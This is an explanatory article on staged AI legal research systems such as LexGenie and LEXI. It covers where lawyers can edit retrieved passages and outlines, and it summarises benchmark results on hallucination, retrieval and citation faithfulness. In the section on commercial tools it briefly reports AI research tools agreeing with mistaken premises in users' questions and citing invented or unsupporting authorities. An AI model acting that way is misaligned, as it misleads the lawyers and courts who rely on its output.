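# Human review checkpoints in AI-generated legal research: editing retrieved passages and outlines before the text is written

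## How an AI legal report is built in stages, and where a lawyer can step in

Legal research means finding the statutes and court decisions that bear on a question and working out what they mean taken together. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write up the results as a report. Several research groups have built systems that do this in stages. The software collects passages from judgments or other documents, sorts them under headings, and then writes the text. A few of these systems pause at checkpoints, where a lawyer can inspect and change the passages or headings before the next stage uses them. The more familiar safeguard is final review, in which the lawyer checks the finished text. Lawyers have to do that anyway, so the practical question is what a checkpoint adds.

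The reports discussed here cover many cases at once. A summary of one judgment cannot show how a principle has shifted over twenty years. For that, lawyers use works compiled by hand. The registry of the European Court of Human Rights maintains guides to the court's case law, and German practitioners consult commentaries, large books that go through a code section by section and collect the arguments over each disputed term. In *LexGenie*, Santosh, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe a system with checkpoints for the European Court's case law. They want to automate the job because it takes a great deal of labour and the case law keeps growing. The LEXI system in *From Data Room to Report* (2026) is designed to produce a similar document for company takeovers, a due diligence report on the target's contracts and liabilities.

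If a lawyer asks a chatbot for the report without supplying sources, the model has to answer from what it learned in training. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 413 research questions written by practising US attorneys. The best model answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly when it could search the web and a case-law database, and 8.7% when it had to answer in one go without tools.

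Pasting all the sources into the prompt has a different problem, which is that they may not fit. Prior, Wais and Grabmair (2026), in *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation*, collected the German Federal Court of Justice's decisions on a single provision, section 280 of the Civil Code on damages for breach of duty. The decisions came to 3,191 paragraphs and some 927,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Even when the material fits, models tend to overlook what is in the middle of a long input. Santosh and colleagues had a legal expert rate text for ten headings, written either from all the retrieved paragraphs at once or from batches of 25. The single prompt scored 3.9 out of 5 for how well the citations supported the text, and the batches scored 4.5. With one rater and ten headings, this is only a hint, but it also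 favors splitting up the material.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes from passages found by a search instead of from its training alone. A staged report system adds more steps to RAG.

### The stages

The German system runs from start to finish without human help, so it shows clearly how the automated process works. Prior and colleagues downloaded 4,555 decisions and built commentaries on four provisions of the Civil Code.

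First the software splits the sources into passages, the units it can later retrieve and cite. In this case, each passage was a numbered or separate paragraph of the court's reasons. Paragraphs under 100 characters, mostly signatures and headings, were removed.

The next stage was indexing. A language model summarised each paragraph, focusing on how the court applied the provision, and extracted keywords from the summary. A second model turned the keywords into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then match by meaning as well as by wording, so a search for "nervous shock" can find a paragraph that mentions only psychological trauma.

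Retrieval was simple here because the researchers took every available decision that cited the provision. Most systems instead start from a user's question and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search found, and precision is the share of found items that are relevant. Suppose a database has 40 paragraphs relevant to a question, and a search returns 50 paragraphs, 30 of them relevant. Its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. A lawyer can work out the precision by reading the 50 paragraphs, but can't work out the recall from them because the search didn't return the other ten relevant paragraphs.

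The system then groups the passages by theme. Prior and colleagues used a clustering algorithm that needs at least 20 entries to form a group and discards any that fit no group. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it favours points that courts repeat. A lone paragraph could be irrelevant, or it could come from the first decision to break with an old line of authority, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between the two.

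A model wrote a heading for each group, using the five entries nearest the group's centre. The ordered headings and subheadings form the outline, which is the table of contents from which a system writes the report. Some systems plan first and search afterwards. *LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system of the same name that splits the user's question into three to five subtasks, gathers statutes and cases for each, and merges the results into a report with six fixed parts. Because the searches follow the plan, a poor plan limits what the system looks for.

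The model usually writes the text one heading at a time. *A Tale of Two Graphs*, a 2026 paper, describes a report generator for general topics whose writing model is instructed to keep the exact wording and numbering of every heading and to cite only the evidence supplied. LawCompass gives each source a numbered tag, instructs the model to cite only tags from its catalogue, and turns the tags into links to the original sources.

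Tags of this sort make it hard to cite a case that does not exist. They do much less to ensure citation faithfulness, the degree to which a cited passage supports the statement it is attached to. In the German test, a legally trained member of the team rated the commentaries blind. Two of the four models, all from 2024 and early 2025, averaged a perfect 5 for matching headings to content. None averaged above 3.75 for citation faithfulness, although all four worked from real court paragraphs.

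### Where a lawyer can step in

A lawyer can readily understand two of the pipeline's intermediate products, the list of passages and the outline, while few lawyers would know how to work with an embedding. A lawyer can take the same five actions on both the list and the outline, but with rather different effects.

| Action | On the passages | On the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The lawyer reads the retrieved paragraphs, if need be in the full judgment. | The lawyer compares the headings with the issues that the question raises. |
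| Reorder | The lawyer moves the leading judgment to the top of the list. | The lawyer puts a threshold question, such as whether the claim is in time, ahead of the merits. |
| Delete | The lawyer removes a paragraph that is off the point or no longer good law. | The lawyer drops a heading on an issue the client does not have. |
| Add | The lawyer puts in a judgment that the search missed. | The lawyer inserts a heading for a neglected issue, and the system must then find material for it. |
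| Rename | The lawyer corrects the label or note on a passage, say from "rule" to "exception". | The lawyer rewords a heading, which can change what the system searches for and what it writes. |

An edit of this kind is only worth making if it carries through to the later stages. Some systems search the database again for every heading, which can bring back a paragraph the lawyer has already deleted. LawCompass displays its subtask reports so that users can judge whether it has covered the important angles, but this is not a checkpoint, because viewing them does not change the final report.

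### What counts as reliable

An AI legal report is reliable if its statements are true, its citations support them, it leaves out no authority that matters to the answer, and the law in it is current. A report can meet one of these conditions and fail another. It may state a rule correctly but cite a case about something else, and an accurate account of a 2015 judgment is misleading if parliament rewrote the statute in 2020.

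A partly correct answer is less useful in law than in most fields, because one missed exception can reverse the advice. Drozdov and colleagues therefore count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion and all its cited sources check out. Their best model earned 85.4% of the available marks, but its rate of fully correct answers was about half that.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, divides the failures into two kinds. An error of commission is something wrong in the text, such as a citation to a decision no court ever gave. An error of omission is something missing that should be there, such as an Appellate Division ruling that binds the New York trial court receiving the brief. A reader can check the invented case against a database, but nothing in the brief shows that the ruling is missing, and Williams concludes that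 the only way to find it is to do the research again. That is a little too strong, since a specialist may already know the ruling, but it holds for a lawyer working in an unfamiliar area.

Recent tests have found frequent errors in AI legal research. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. It found at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 8% of answers from the best system and 48% from the worst. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and Hariri, 2026) measured accuracy on surveys of US state statutes at 58% for Westlaw's AI tool and 64% for LexisNexis's. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with fully correct answers to 55.77% of questions.

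Some of the errors reach court. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, usually fake citations. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported a count of 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 376 in the third, and most of the total involves people without a lawyer, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

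Reports with fewer hallucinations can still be incomplete. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a law-specific OpenAI model first on a set of client tasks, such as reviewing the contracts in an acquisition. The model produced about one material hallucination per 33 tasks and met 94.4% of the grading criteria, but it got everything right on only 20.8% of tasks. Hallucinations can explain few of those failures. In the rest, the model must have missed or misjudged something, which is harder for a reviewer to spot than a fake case name.

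### The argument for a checkpoint, and the argument against

One argument for checkpoints is that early errors carry through to later stages. Suppose a search on psychological injury in tort also returns a dozen paragraphs about contract damages. The clustering step groups them because they are similar, the group gets a heading, and the writing model produces a page of fluent, accurately cited text on a subject nobody asked about. A lawyer checking the search results could have deleted those paragraphs in a minute. Das and colleagues make the related point that a false statement in a RAG answer may come from the retrieval, the writing or the interaction of the two, and it is hard to tell which from the answer alone.

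A lawyer can also review an outline of thirty headings in a few minutes, while the report written from it may run to dozens of pages. A missing heading may also be easier to notice than a missing sentence, at least for someone who knows how the subject is normally laid out. Retrieved passages take longer to check. Santosh and colleagues' system gives the writing model 25 paragraphs at a time for each subsection, so a full report could rest on several hundred.

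However, a lawyer who has edited the passages and the outline must still review the final text, because the writing model can misstate a good source. Williams describes a "verification-value paradox", in which the time AI saves is spent checking its output. A checkpoint adds to that checking. If the lawyer's hours are fixed, time spent on the outline may leave less for the final review.

A checkpoint might also create false confidence, because a lawyer who has approved the outline may treat the finished report as already half verified. Williams's broader complaint about the New York rules is that they require procedure instead of evidence, since a signature certifies that a review took place without showing whether it caught anything. An "approve outline" button could easily have the same problem.

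Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking, when one's own check would have shown an error. A lawyer who sees twenty plausible passages may assume the search is complete. This is the hardest problem for passage checkpoints because the list, like the final text, doesn't show what the search missed. A lawyer can fix an omission only by already knowing the missing case or by running a separate search. Editing can also do harm, because an advocate who cuts passages with the client's interests in mind may remove the adverse authority that the report most needed.

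Both arguments are plausible, but neither is evidence. The disagreement is over whether checkpoints lead to appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams notes that this is measured by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. At a passage checkpoint, these measures become the share of sound passages the lawyer keeps and the share of bad ones the lawyer removes. Missing authorities that the lawyer adds need a separate count. A fair trial would give two groups of lawyers the same question, system and total time. One group would edit the passages and outline before a shorter final review, and the other would spend all its time on the finished text. If one group had more time, its reports might be better because of the extra attention, regardless of the stage at which the lawyers gave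 it.

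## LexGenie and LEXI: what lawyers can edit and what was tested

Neither the LexGenie team nor the LEXI team has reported a trial of that kind. Their papers explain how the systems work and report separate tests of some parts. The designs are still worth comparing because they use a lawyer's edits differently. LEXI drafts only from findings a lawyer has reviewed, while LexGenie searches its whole database again after the lawyer finishes editing.

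### How LexGenie gets from a topic to a report

Much of LexGenie's processing happens before a user enters a topic. Santosh and colleagues took the European Court of Human Rights' judgments from HUDOC, the court's public database, and split them into numbered paragraphs. A small language model then reduced each paragraph to a line of keyphrases. LexGenie stores embeddings of the keyphrases instead of the full text, so that search matches depend more on legal concepts and less on the facts of each case.

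In the original paragraph of the paper's own example, an applicant argues that a urine sample taken without his consent amounted to torture. The keyphrases include "forced medical intervention", "lack of consent" and "torture", but none of them shows that this was the applicant's argument rather than the court's finding, so a search on them would treat the two alike. A lawyer who opens the paragraph will see the difference in a few seconds, which makes a passage checkpoint well suited to catching this kind of error.

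When the user enters a topic, LexGenie retrieves paragraphs using maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method that balances relevance against novelty. A plain search would return the paragraphs closest to the topic, and many of them would make the same point. Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization* (1998), illustrate this problem with a reporter researching air disasters who gets more than thirty results in a row about the same crash.

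MMR picks passages one at a time. At each step it gives every remaining candidate Dᵢ a score and takes the candidate with the highest:

score(Dᵢ) = λ · Sim₁(Dᵢ, Q) − (1 − λ) · max Sim₂(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here Q is the query, and Sim₁ measures how similar the candidate is to it. Sim₂ measures how similar the candidate is to Dⱼ, a passage the software has already picked. The formula takes the maximum of Sim₂ over all the picked passages, so only the closest match lowers the candidate's score. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the formula ranks passages by relevance alone, and at λ = 0 it ranks them only by how much they differ from those already picked.

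Suppose the topic is LGBTI rights and the software has already picked a paragraph about adoption. Another adoption paragraph has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 0.95 to the paragraph already picked. A paragraph about asylum has similarities of 0.7 and 0.3. With λ at 0.5, the adoption paragraph scores −0.025 and the asylum paragraph 0.2, so the software picks the asylum paragraph. With λ at 0.9, the scores are 0.715 and 0.6, so it picks the adoption paragraph. In Goldstein and Carbonell's test on news stories about Brazil's debt, lowering λ from 1 to 0.7 moved a duplicate article from ninth place to nineteenth out of twenty. λ can therefore determine which subjects reach the outline, but Santosh and colleagues do not report the value they used.

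MMR has a drawback in law, where repetition can be significant. The Strasbourg court often restates the principles of a leading judgment in later ones, in nearly the same words. MMR will tend to pick one of these paragraphs and rank the others lower, but its formula doesn't favour the leading judgment over a routine one that copies it. Santosh and colleagues list a related limitation: LexGenie doesn't rank material by legal importance, so it can include peripheral or outdated paragraphs.

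LexGenie then clusters the paragraphs with the same algorithm Prior and colleagues used for their German commentaries. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, writes a heading for each cluster from five representative paragraphs. In a further call, the model receives only the list of headings, which it merges and reorders into an outline.

At the writing stage, LexGenie runs a new search for each lowest-level heading, using that heading and the ones above it as the query. GPT-4o-mini writes the subsection from the first 25 paragraphs found, then revises its text with each further batch of 25 until none remain. LexGenie prompts the model to use only paragraphs strictly related to the heading and to cite them by number, then turns the numbers into links to the judgments.

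### Which edits reach the text

LexGenie's interface follows these steps, and the user can intervene at most of them.

| Step | What the user may change |
|---|---|
| Search | The number of judgments to retrieve and the similarity threshold |
| Retrieved paragraphs | The order of the list; the user can also remove paragraphs or add others from anywhere in the database |
| Clusters | No direct control |
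| Outline | The headings and subheadings |
| Writing | Whether to generate one section or the whole report |

A binding edit is a human change to an intermediate output that later stages must use. LexGenie's outline edits look binding, because the model writes under the headings the lawyer approves. The search query also includes each heading and its parent headings, so moving "Adoption" from "Family life" to "Discrimination" can change which paragraphs the search returns, even if the lawyer only meant to tidy the outline.

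Edits to the list of passages are less certain to carry through to the text. Suppose a lawyer deletes a paragraph on gender recognition because the court later changed its position. The deletion affects the clusters, which in turn affect the headings. But if the outline still has a heading on gender recognition, LexGenie searches the whole database for material to put under it, and the deleted paragraph is likely to rank high. Santosh and colleagues do not say whether the software excludes deleted paragraphs from this search. If it doesn't, the lawyer may be worse off than with no checkpoint, because they have good reason to think the paragraph is gone.

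A judgment that the lawyer adds helps to shape the outline, but the search for each heading has to retrieve it again, so it could be missing from the report. Reordering the list may have no effect, because the clustering algorithm uses the distances between embeddings, not the order of the paragraphs.

These problems look easy to fix. The software could keep a list of deleted paragraphs and filter them out of every later search, and it could put the lawyer's additions into the first batch of 25. *TSAssistant* (2026), a paper on a system that drafts safety assessments of drug targets, describes a somewhat similar approach, in which experts' corrections gradually change the constraints on retrieval. The human check in that system comes later than in LexGenie. Experts review each section after the software drafts it, so that a mistake about, say, the effect of disabling a gene doesn't spread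 into the sections that combine the findings.

### What one expert scored

The published scores all concern LexGenie's automated output. To test the outlines, Santosh and colleagues drew 20 topics at random from the court's case-law guides and ran them through LexGenie and three altered versions. One version indexed the full paragraphs instead of keyphrases, one searched without MMR, and one skipped reorganising the headings. Oana Ichim, a legal expert and the paper's third author, scored the outlines from 1 to 5.

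| Version | Relevance to topic | Consistent subtopics | Distinct clusters | Logical flow | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexGenie | 3.95 | 3.75 | 3.70 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Full paragraphs indexed | 3.85 | 3.50 | 3.45 | 3.60 | 3.10 |
| No MMR | 3.90 | 3.70 | 3.55 | 3.85 | 3.00 |
| No reorganising | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.45 | 3.55 | 3.20 |

The differences between versions are small. Dropping MMR lowered the average completeness score by a quarter of a point, or five points across 20 outlines, and the paper includes no test of whether a gap that size could be due to chance. It also isn't clear whether Ichim knew which version produced each outline.

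Completeness scored lowest in every version, which suggests that a lawyer could improve it most. But none of the rows includes a human edit. To measure what the outline checkpoint adds, the team would have needed only a fifth row for the same 20 outlines after a lawyer had spent perhaps ten minutes editing each one, preferably with a different person doing the scoring.

Santosh and colleagues also had a language model score the outlines. On the four criteria other than completeness, its averages for LexGenie were 0.2 to 0.7 points above Ichim's. For completeness, they gave the model the official guide's table of contents for comparison, and the two averages were 3.27 and 3.25. Similar averages don't prove that the model and Ichim gave low scores to the same outlines. Still, where a good reference outline exists, a model's comparison with it might help a lawyer at the checkpoint.

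The test of the written text used ten headings from the official guides, written by the court's registry, instead of headings from LexGenie's own outlines. This comes close to testing what LexGenie writes after an expert has corrected the outline. The sections written in batches scored 4.9 for relevance and 4.5 for citation faithfulness, organisation and completeness. No sections were written under LexGenie's own headings for comparison, so the test can't show how much the better headings helped.

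Sections scored 4.5 for completeness, meaning how well each one covers its heading. Outlines scored 3.25, meaning how well the headings cover the topic. Because the two scores measure different things, the lower one does not show that the outline is the weaker part. A report could score 4.5 on every section and still omit a whole area of law. The scores are consistent with spending a lawyer's time on the outline, but they cannot establish that this is the best use of that time.

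### Gaps that a new heading could fill

Santosh and colleagues looked more closely at one complete report, on the rights of LGBTI persons. They liked its account of how the court built up protection from Articles 8 (private life) and 14 (discrimination) of the Convention, although neither article mentions LGBTI people. They also found serious gaps. The report overlooked states' positive obligations (duties to act, not just to refrain from interfering), migration, and protection against hate crime. Its sections were also poorly connected.

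The court's registry publishes a guide on the same subject, the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on the case-law of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), and the edition of 31 August 2025 has headings for all three missing subjects. That edition is a few months newer than the LexGenie paper, and the one available at the time may have been laid out differently. Still, it suggests that a lawyer could have noticed the gaps by comparing the two tables of contents.

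Hate crime is the easiest gap to fill. The guide has a single heading on the duty to prevent violence motivated by hatred and to investigate discriminatory motives, and a lawyer could have typed something similar into LexGenie's outline. Migration is a little harder because the guide covers it in more than one place. It discusses asylum seekers' protection from return to a country where they risk ill-treatment, with subheadings on risk, credibility and detention, but it covers residence permits under discrimination. One new heading called "Migration" might have retrieved only some of this material.

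Positive obligations are harder to add because they apply across the whole subject. The guide covers them separately under private and family life, freedom of expression, demonstrations and discrimination. A lawyer could insert one chapter on them, but the existing sections would still describe only part of the state's duties. Adding a subheading to each chapter would be better, but it requires someone who already knows how the case law is organised.

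LexGenie writes each subsection without the text of the others, so it can't note that a case on banned marches also matters for discrimination. Editing the headings wouldn't fully fix this, so a lawyer would have to add such connections to the finished report.

New headings work only because LexGenie searches again before writing. If it had to write from the paragraphs approved at the start, a new heading on migration might have had almost nothing under it, since the first search had not found enough on migration to form a section. The repeat search may also bring back a deleted paragraph, but filtering out deleted paragraphs would remove most of that risk while still letting lawyers repair omissions.

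A lawyer with the official guide can find these gaps easily but has less need of LexGenie's report. The system would be most useful on topics without a guide, where a missing heading is harder to notice. In the LGBTI example, editing the outline could have filled two or three of the gaps, but the example doesn't show how often a lawyer would think to make such an edit.

### LEXI drafts only from reviewed findings

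LEXI has stricter limits on what reaches the draft. The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS developed it with the Cologne law firm GÖRG. *From Data Room to Report* (November 2026) presents LEXI as work in progress and shows sketches of an interface that is still changing. LEXI's source material is the data room, a collection of contracts, filings and other records that a company for sale opens to the buyer's lawyers.

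Lawyers can review LEXI's work at two points before it drafts anything. First, they confirm each document's type, which a model selects from a list of 72. The confirmed type determines which questions the model answers about the document, such as which country's law governs a contract. Lawyers then check the answers, each of which comes with an explanation, quotations and page numbers. The software searches the document for each quotation and highlights it on the page, so a missing highlight may mean the quotation is inaccurate. Lawyers can correct the answer, add a recommendation and rate the risk.

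The model also has to report when it finds no answer to a question, which exposes some omissions that a list of search results would not. If the entry for "change of control" reads "not found", the lawyer knows to look for the clause. This only works for questions already on the list, so the lawyer will miss an unusual clause that no question covers unless they happen to read it.

Once the review is complete, LEXI drafts the report from the lawyers' corrected answers, comments and ratings. It does not use an answer as a fact in the report unless a lawyer has reviewed it. If the reviewed record has nothing on a topic, LEXI leaves that part of the table empty, whereas LexGenie would look for more material.

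LEXI makes the lawyers' edits binding in two ways. First, the drafting model works from the reviewed record, so it should not have access to rejected answers. Second, the model receives the lawyers' risk ratings, and the prompt describes them as "binding inputs" which it may not reassess. The second method is weaker because it depends on the model following the instruction, which it will usually do. Software that copied the ratings straight into the table would avoid that dependence. The drafting model also selects the findings relevant to each topic, so it could still leave out something that a lawyer had carefully checked.

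There may be a gap in review at an earlier step, when documents are labeled. When several labels seem plausible, LEXI shows the lawyer a ranked list, but a single clear label "can be applied directly". This focuses the lawyer's time on the uncertain documents, but a wrong label could go unreviewed if the model is confident in it.

The test results give some reason to worry about that. The team tried several OpenAI models on two data rooms from real German transactions, one with 76 documents and the other with 73. In its better setting, GPT-5.4 put the annotators' preferred label first for 98.1% of documents in one room and 95.2% in the other. In the 73-document room, its suggestions left out the preferred label for three documents (4.1%), and it suggested an average of only 1.08 labels per document. Most documents therefore had a single label that could go through without review. If those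 three documents were among them, and their labels were wrong rather than just the annotators' second choice, LEXI would have applied the wrong questions to them and the lawyer might not have known.

The evidence on the answers themselves is weaker. A human expert compared 41 of them with reference answers, and all 41 matched. The team considers this sample too small for a robust estimate of accuracy. Even if the sample were random, a system with a true error rate of around 7% would get all 41 right about one time in twenty. The comparison also left out the supporting quotations, which a lawyer reviewing the answers would rely on to check them quickly.

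No one has formally evaluated the report stage, so it is unknown whether the drafting model keeps the lawyers' ratings unchanged, puts findings under the right topics or omits any findings. The team wants a larger study to record how often lawyers edit the answers and what kinds of edits they make. That would show how much the lawyers catch, but testing whether their edits improve the final report would also require drafting a report from the uncorrected answers and comparing the two.

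LexGenie could not adopt LEXI's rule unchanged. A data room is a closed collection, and for a given contract the lawyers know most of the questions in advance. A report on case law, by contrast, may draw on several hundred paragraphs from a database covering decades of judgments. Requiring a lawyer to approve each paragraph would use up much of the time the system is meant to save. Making deletions binding and leaving the rest of the search open seems a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested it.

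### Commentaries that no lawyer edited

Prior and colleagues generated German commentaries with a similar pipeline that had no checkpoints. Their human rater gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 an average of 3.75 out of 5 for citation faithfulness, GPT-4o 3.5 and the reasoning model o3 3.25. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an automatic judge, gave GPT-4o 2.75 and each of the others 3.25.

LexGenie's 4.5 is clearly higher, but the checkpoints don't explain the difference, because nobody used them in LexGenie's test either. The studies also had different raters and different tasks. Ichim scored single sections that the model had written from the court's paragraphs. The German rater scored whole commentaries written from GPT-4o's summaries of the paragraphs, and summarizing can change the meaning.

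In the German results, o3, the stronger reasoning model, scored higher than GPT-4o on logical ordering (4.75 against 2.75) and on keeping sections distinct (4.75 against 2.5), but slightly lower on citation faithfulness (3.25 against 3.5). If newer models follow the same pattern, lawyers will have less to correct in the order and grouping of an outline, and more of the remaining errors will arise during writing, after both checkpoints, when only a final review can catch them. Each score is an average of one rater's scores for four commentaries, and the models are now old, so the pattern may not hold.

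None of the commentaries weighed competing interpretations, although German lawyers expect this of a commentary. Prior and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because they had court decisions but no access to the scholarly literature. A checkpoint would help only if the lawyer could add outside material. LexGenie's users can add paragraphs, but only from the court's case law already in the database.

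The best checkpoint in the German system may be a review of the paragraphs it discards because they fit no cluster. Anyone who knows the field could skim them for new or unusual decisions, which is easier than guessing what the search might have missed.

### What the legal publishers offer

The large legal publishers advertise control over the work, but in 2026 they have also been removing steps. The following is based on their own descriptions and on trade reporting about their launches. None of these sources includes a test of whether editing a plan or a list of authorities improves the result.

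Thomson Reuters' Westlaw Brief Builder, announced in August 2026, is the commercial product closest to a checkpoint on both passages and outline. The software proposes arguments for a court brief, and the lawyer picks which to pursue. It then researches each one, and the lawyer decides which facts and authorities belong in the brief before drafting begins. Colbert (2026) explains the company's reasoning in *A polished draft is not a legal argument*: much of the promised saving disappears if a lawyer has to reconstruct the research behind a finished draft before trusting it. The argument is sensible, though Colbert runs the company's litigation product and has an interest in promoting it.

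A screen in Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (2026) shows the proposed arguments with ratings of their strength. The ratings might help a hurried lawyer, or might lead the lawyer to accept the highest-rated arguments without much thought. Colbert also describes agents that carry out research at each stage. As with LexGenie's repeat search, it is unclear whether an authority that the lawyer rejects at one stage can come back at the next.

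The rebuilt CoCounsel Legal, launched in the same month, instead puts the lawyer's review after the draft, according to Thomson Reuters' descriptions. The lawyer describes a matter in plain language and CoCounsel "handles the rest", as the release notes put it. Thomson Reuters' *From assistance to orchestration* calls the need to choose tools and prompts a "hidden tax" and promises complete documents from a single request. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026), the system drafts a plan, works through the legal issues and delivers a single product that the lawyer can then revise. Links let the lawyer check each citation. For research reports in Britain and Canada, the company also sells a verification tool that sets the report's assertions beside supporting passages. In Britain, CoCounsel also looks for relevant law that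 the report may have missed, so it tries to deal with omissions at final review.

LexisNexis has kept a review step before the work begins. LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026) reported in May that the company's Protégé assistant presents a structured plan before carrying it out, and LexisNexis' *Legal AI Drafting & Agentic Work* invites users to review, edit and approve the plan. The plan is a list of tasks, not an outline of the report. LawNext's *LexisNexis Unveils Legal Intelligence Engine, Rebuilding Protégé Around Dynamic Agentic Orchestration* (2026) gives correcting the jurisdiction and adding or removing data sources as examples of edits. Both can matter a great deal, since research under the wrong state's law is useless. But choosing data sources gives lawyers much less precise control than choosing the paragraphs to cite.

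The August version of Protégé also replaced fixed workflows with software that can bring in more information, check its own output, and redo the work. This may well improve the drafts, but it makes the lawyer's approval harder to interpret, because the plan approved at the start may not describe what the system ended up doing. LexisNexis shows users each step and the sources it draws on, but LawNext does not report whether the system needs new approval when it changes the plan.

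Wolters Kluwer's assistant Libra lets lawyers choose research sources and, by default, asks permission before creating a Word document on its own initiative. The lawyer approves only the creation of the document, and the software determines its contents. In another 2026 update, Libra replaced what its changelog calls "older fixed planning steps" with a running account of the model's reasoning, with one row for each search. A lawyer reading the account may spot a search that has gone wrong, but reading it does not change what the later stages use.

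## Tests of single components: how far an edit carries into the text

No one has tested how much a complete legal research system's reports would improve if a lawyer made every correct edit at a checkpoint, but researchers have tested the parts separately. Some gave a model the right passage and counted how often it then answered correctly. Others improved a plan and scored the report that the system wrote from it. The results give a rough upper limit on what a checkpoint can achieve, since real lawyers will miss some errors and add a few of their own.

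### Errors that start with the passages

The most detailed breakdown of errors in commercial tools dates from spring 2024. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third of them. Each tool displayed the documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer to work out what had probably gone wrong.

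The percentages below are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers. They don't add up to 100 because an answer could have several causes. The last column is an inference from the causes, since the study did not test checkpoints.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | What a lawyer could do at a passage checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% | Delete the stray passages and add the right ones |
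| Inapplicable authority, such as an overruled case or one from the wrong jurisdiction | 38% | 23% | 34% | Delete it, if the list shows its court, date and status |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% | Very little, because the passage itself is sound |
| Agreeing with a mistaken premise in the question | 6% | 0% | 3% | Very little, unless a passage happens to correct the premise |

Poor retrieval or inapplicable authority contributed to up to 43% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and up to 85% of Lexis's, so the value of a checkpoint would have differed considerably between the two products.

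When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept. A criminal lawyer would notice the error as soon as they saw the passage. Deleting the passage would not be enough, though, because the tool would still need a source on the right doctrine.

Westlaw's tool, by contrast, retrieved a relevant decision about property in the online game Second Life, then reported the defendant's announcement as the court's view. A lawyer at a checkpoint would have had good reason to approve that passage. A note attached to the passage and passed to the writing model, such as "defendant's statement, not the holding", might have prevented the mistake, but nobody has tested this.

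One error is also easier to catch in the retrieved passages than in the finished text. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software withheld citations to cases carrying a warning flag. A lawyer checking the answer would have no citation to follow up, but a list of retrieved passages would show the overruled case and its flag.

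### What happens when the right passage is there

Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, measured how much the answers improve when the search is better. They wrote 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each tied to one passage in a reference book for the state's judges. They paired three search models with two writing models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and kept the rest of the system the same.

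The best search model found the intended passage for 86% of questions, and 94% of the answers were correct. The other two found it for 52% and 53%, with 76.5% and 74% of answers correct. Finding the passage for 34 more questions in a hundred therefore produced about 18 more correct answers. The gain in correct answers was smaller because the writing models could often answer without the intended passage, usually from others that covered the same point. Changing the writing model changed the share of correct answers by less than two points.

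GPT-5.2 also invented more when a passage was missing. The retrieved passages supported 97% of its answers with the best search model, and 87% and 82% with the other two. Adding a missing authority could therefore prevent an invented claim as well as correct an omission, because the model has less to fill in on its own.

Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval limits how well many legal RAG systems can perform. Their test's design favours that conclusion, because they wrote each question so that, as far as possible, answering it required one particular passage, and they avoided the passage's wording, which makes the search harder. They also disclose that their company makes the winning search model. Still, the gap is large, and a test outside law supports the same conclusion. *VELD-QA* (2026) covers questions about long documents with charts and other visual material. Claude models and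 GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points below their results with exactly the right pages when the search returned every page needed, but 35 to 39 points below when it missed one.

Older and smaller models benefited less. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, found that Llama 3 8B gained at most 20% on the benchmark's questions even with the correct passage in the prompt. At that rate, finding the passage for 10% more questions would add only about 2% more correct answers. GPT-4o-mini also struggled to apply the right passage to bar exam questions, although retrieved statutes raised its accuracy on yes-or-no housing questions by more than 23 points. Adding passages thus appears to have become more useful as models have improved.

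Citing the right source is a separate problem from answering correctly. Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, gave a small Gemini model 300 multiple-choice questions from the entrance exams for Polish legal traineeships. Without any sources, the model chose the right option for 92.7% of questions but named the correct article of the statute for only 47%. When Cengiz supplied the governing article, the share of correct citations rose to 70.3%. That share is lower partly because 36 questions had no article to supply. But even if all the correct citations came from the other 264, the model failed to name the supplied article about one time in five.

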